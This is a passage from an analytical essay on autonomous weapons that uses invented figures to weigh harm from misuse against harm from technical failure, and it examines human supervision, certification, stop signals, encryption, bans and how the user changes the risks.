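In a hypothetical case, an army uses an autonomous weapon 1,000 times, and misuse and technical failure are each expected to harm 200 people, for a total of 400, or 0.4 per use. Halving the failure rate lowers the expected harm to 0.3 per use. If the army still uses the weapon 1,000 times, the total falls to 300. But if commanders trust the improved weapon enough to use it 2,000 times, misuse harms 400 people and failure harms 200, for a total of 600. The total falls only if use grows by less than a third, to fewer than about 1,333 uses (400 ÷ 0.3).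 Even if the weapon never failed, doubling its use would mean that misuse alone harmed 400 people.

These numbers are invented and make the two dangers equal at the start. If each case of misuse harms four times as many people as each failure, misuse does more harm overall whenever it happens more than a quarter as often as failure. The model also assumes that the rate of misuse stays the same, that no incident counts as both misuse and failure, and that every extra use is an additional attack.

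That last assumption matters most. If the extra 1,000 uses replace artillery strikes that would each have harmed more than 0.2 civilians on average, the improved weapon reduces total harm even though its use has doubled. The result also depends on how much misuse grows with use. If a few criminal commanders misuse the weapon ten times regardless of how often others use it, doubling its use leaves the total at 400. If a more reliable weapon attracts more people who want to misuse it, and the rate of misuse rises to 2%, the total reaches 1,000.

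Heller defends autonomous weapons but gives a good reason to expect them to be used more. Voters in democracies are less willing to support a war when their own soldiers die, and experiments have found that foreign civilian deaths reduce support too. Weapons that spared both would make it easier for governments to go to war. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but notes that it applies equally to most of the more precise weapons of the past century. Giving up autonomous weapons would also lead to the deaths of soldiers defending their country against invasion.

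The total also doesn't show how quickly the harm happens. An army has a chance to correct its software after a few separate failures, but a fault shared by many weapons may do all its damage in one morning.

### Remedies that work against each other

In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) writes that most policy proposals for managing the risks of military AI rely heavily on human control, and argues that policymakers need to distinguish the several forms it can take. For example, a supervisor who can only stop an attack has much less scope for wrongdoing than one who can also choose a new target or overrule the weapon's refusal to fire.

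Suppose supervisors in the model stop a quarter of the 40 failures, which spares 50 people. If their controls also let them redirect the weapon, and this leads to three more cases of misuse that harm 60 people, the human check has harmed ten more people than it spared. A control that can only stop the weapon prevents supervisors from redirecting it, although they could still misuse the control, for example by stopping a gun from defending a ship.

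Supervisors may also trust machines too much or too little. Heller attributes the Vincennes crew's disregard for the altitude on its own computers to too little trust. Monitoring a screen for hours is tiring, and people who relax their attention tend to make errors when they suddenly have to act. In a report for CNAS (2017), a researcher with long experience of the Patriot air-defence system concluded that the technology might be the easiest part of automation to get right, because the human problems are often harder to solve.

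Heller would therefore rely less on supervision during an attack and more on "meaningful human certification". Before the battle, people would choose a lawful type of target and check that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. Because they would have time to think and would not be under fire, they should make fewer mistakes out of haste or fear. Certification would do less to prevent planned crimes, since the person who approves the mission may be the one planning them. It would protect against misuse only if someone independent of the commander also had to agree.

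A stop signal also involves a trade-off between failure and misuse. It needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to take control. According to Scharre, greater autonomy makes hijacking easier in one respect, because the hijacker only has to change the weapon's instructions, not fly it. Engineers can reduce the danger by designing a receiver that accepts orders to stop but not orders to attack. A hijacker could then disable an army's drones, which might get soldiers killed, but could not use that receiver to send the drones into a city.

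Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Encrypting a drone's software makes it harder for someone who captures the drone to copy the software or remove its limits. But it also prevents investigators from reading the software. They could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's code only because it was unencrypted. An army could give a decryption key to an outside body, but an army with crimes to hide is unlikely to do so.

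A ban can also address one danger and leave the other. A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects would still allow a drone that reliably finds and kills people on a list, which is the kind a government hunting its opponents would prefer. If the ban covered only weapons that target people, a drone built to hunt tanks could still hit a bus by mistake. The ICRC's two bans therefore cover more of the danger together than either does alone.

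Limits on area, time and number of strikes can reduce harm from both misuse and failure, as long as the user can't change them. If they halved the number of people harmed in each incident of either kind, the total in the model would fall from 400 to 200, and uses could double before it returned to 400. Halving only the failure rate would let uses grow by just a third before the total returned to 400. Keeping the weapons away from civilians similarly reduces the harm from both. Logs also help with both if an outside body can check them for unlawful orders and recurring faults.

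### Who has the weapon?

The same improvement would have very different results for different users. The table uses the model's figures of 20 people harmed by each misuse and 5 by each failure, but each user's rates of misuse and failure are invented.

| User | Misuse rate | Failure rate | People harmed per 1,000 uses | After halving failures | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
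| Disciplined army | 0.1% | 4% | 220 | 120 | 83% |
| Abusive government | 10% | 4% | 2,200 | 2,100 | 5% |
| Armed group | 20% | 20% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 11% |

A disciplined army should concentrate on testing, tight limits and a reliable way to stop an attack, because most of the harm it does comes from failures. It should also track the total number of civilians harmed, because greater use can raise that number even as the failure rate falls. It still needs safeguards against rogue soldiers, but those safeguards will prevent fewer deaths.

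Better engineering does little to prevent harm by an abusive government. Other states can do more by refusing to sell it weapons, obstructing its supply of parts and supporting prosecutions. People inside the country may be able to stop it from building an autonomous force while it still depends on soldiers and police who might refuse its orders.

The armed group does the most harm per use in the table, but it may have only a few drones. With 20 uses, it would harm about 100 people. Secure arms depots, user authentication and controls on explosives could reduce that number. Making the group's drones more reliable might not reduce the total harm. If one in five drones fails on the way to a crowd, halving the failure rate would let 90% arrive instead of 80%. Misuse would then harm 4,500 people per 1,000 uses instead of 4,000, and this increase would cancel the reduction of 500 from fewer failures.

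A weapon can also pass from one kind of user to another. An army may lose its drones to an armed group, sell them to an abusive government, or come under such a government's command after a coup. The drones would keep their better recognition software, but many of the safeguards would depend on whoever then controlled the drones. An army that makes its weapons more reliable therefore has more reason to guard them closely and export them carefully.
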